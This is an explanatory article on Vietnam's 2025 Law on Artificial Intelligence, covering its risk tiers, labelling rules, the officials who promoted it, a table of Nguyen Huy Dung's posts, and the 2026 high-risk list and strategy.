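The science ministry drafted this law quickly. Hung said at a forum on 29 August 2025 that Vietnam would pass it by the end of the year, along with a new AI strategy, an action programme and a code of ethics, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam to pass first artificial intelligence law and unveil national strategy*. The Assembly passed it on 10 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced the AI chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry after that chapter had applied for only two months.

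The new law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk:

| Level | Which systems | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Those that could cause significant harm to life, health, legal rights, the public interest or national security | Assessment against the law's requirements before use, risk management, record keeping and human oversight |
| Medium | Those that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or its output | Transparency, and an explanation to the authorities on request |
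| Low | All others | Few duties |

The company that supplies an AI system classifies its risk before anyone uses it, and notifies the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. This saves officials from examining every product, but it also gives companies a reason to choose a lower risk level. An official list of high-risk systems limits their ability to do so.

Other rules depend on what a system does. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and suppliers must put a machine-readable mark on the sound, images and video their systems generate. Anyone who publishes a deepfake of a real person or event must label it clearly. The law also bans some uses, such as exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable people.

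As passed, the law gave systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 months (until September 2027) in health care, education and finance.

### Who led the AI law?

Hung was the law's main public advocate. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam plans to introduce Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that he announced it again on 15 September 2025, at a Hanoi conference organised by the party's political academy with the security, defence and science ministries. According to VietNamNet, he chaired the event with the academy's director, the minister of public security and a deputy defence minister. Days before the vote, he published an article, *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI* (Nguyen, 2025), in which he called the law "a declaration of the national vision" as well as a legal framework.

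His deputies also spoke for the ministry. Bui The Duy opened a discussion of AI ethics and safety in Hanoi on 2 December and argued that AI should rest on ethics, transparency and social responsibility, according to *Vietnam shapes a new AI vision* (Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology, 2025). Bui Hoang Phuong had attended a meeting of Southeast Asian and Chinese ministers on AI in September, according to *Vietnam makes major strides in AI development* (Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2025).

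His posts at each stage were as follows:

| Date | Event | Dung's post |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | First AI strategy | Deputy Minister of Information and Communications |
| June 2023 | Assembly passes the Law on Electronic Transactions | Deputy Minister of Information and Communications |
| Mid-2024 | Draft Law on Digital Technology Industry goes out for comment | Deputy Minister of Information and Communications |
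| November 2024 | Assembly receives that bill | Chairman of Thai Nguyen |
| June 2025 | Assembly passes it | Chairman of Thai Nguyen, or just departed |
| December 2025 | Assembly passes the Law on Artificial Intelligence | Probably full-time member, Central Steering Committee |
| March 2026 | That law takes effect | Full-time member, Central Steering Committee |
| July 2026 | List of high-risk AI systems | Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism |
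| September 2026 | New AI strategy | Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism |

No published account connects Dung with the text of the AI law. The best argument that he had some part in it is his job at the Central Steering Committee, which oversees Resolution 57. The resolution calls for changes to the law to accommodate new technology. If Dung joined the committee soon after leaving Thai Nguyen, he was there full-time while the science ministry was writing the bill, and he could have commented on drafts or tracked the deadline. But he may have joined as late as January 2026, after the vote.

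### Changes in 2026

The list of high-risk systems came out in July 2026, four months after the law took effect. It was signed by Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung, who is not related to Nguyen Huy Dung as far as anyone has reported. Báo Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) gives the signer's full name and the decision number, 33/2026. Vietnamese usage puts the title before the last part of the name, so readers could easily confuse the two men if an English report mentions only "Deputy PM Dung".

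The new AI strategy took longer than Hung had promised. It runs to 2030, with a vision to 2045, and changes the goal from researching and applying AI to using AI to transform the whole country, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Chiến lược AI mới* (2026).

Nguyen Huy Dung's work for the Government's steering committee could have let him see both documents before publication, but there is no record of whether he influenced them.

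By November the government was also concerned with how its own staff used AI. Vu Hai Quan, the current science minister, said that officials must never put confidential data on AI platforms that fail to meet the security requirements, according to *Cán bộ, công chức sử dụng AI phải tuân thủ nghiêm* (Tạ, 2026). Virtual assistants for officials, which the information ministry promoted in 2023, raise this problem because officials may need to give them internal documents to get useful answers.
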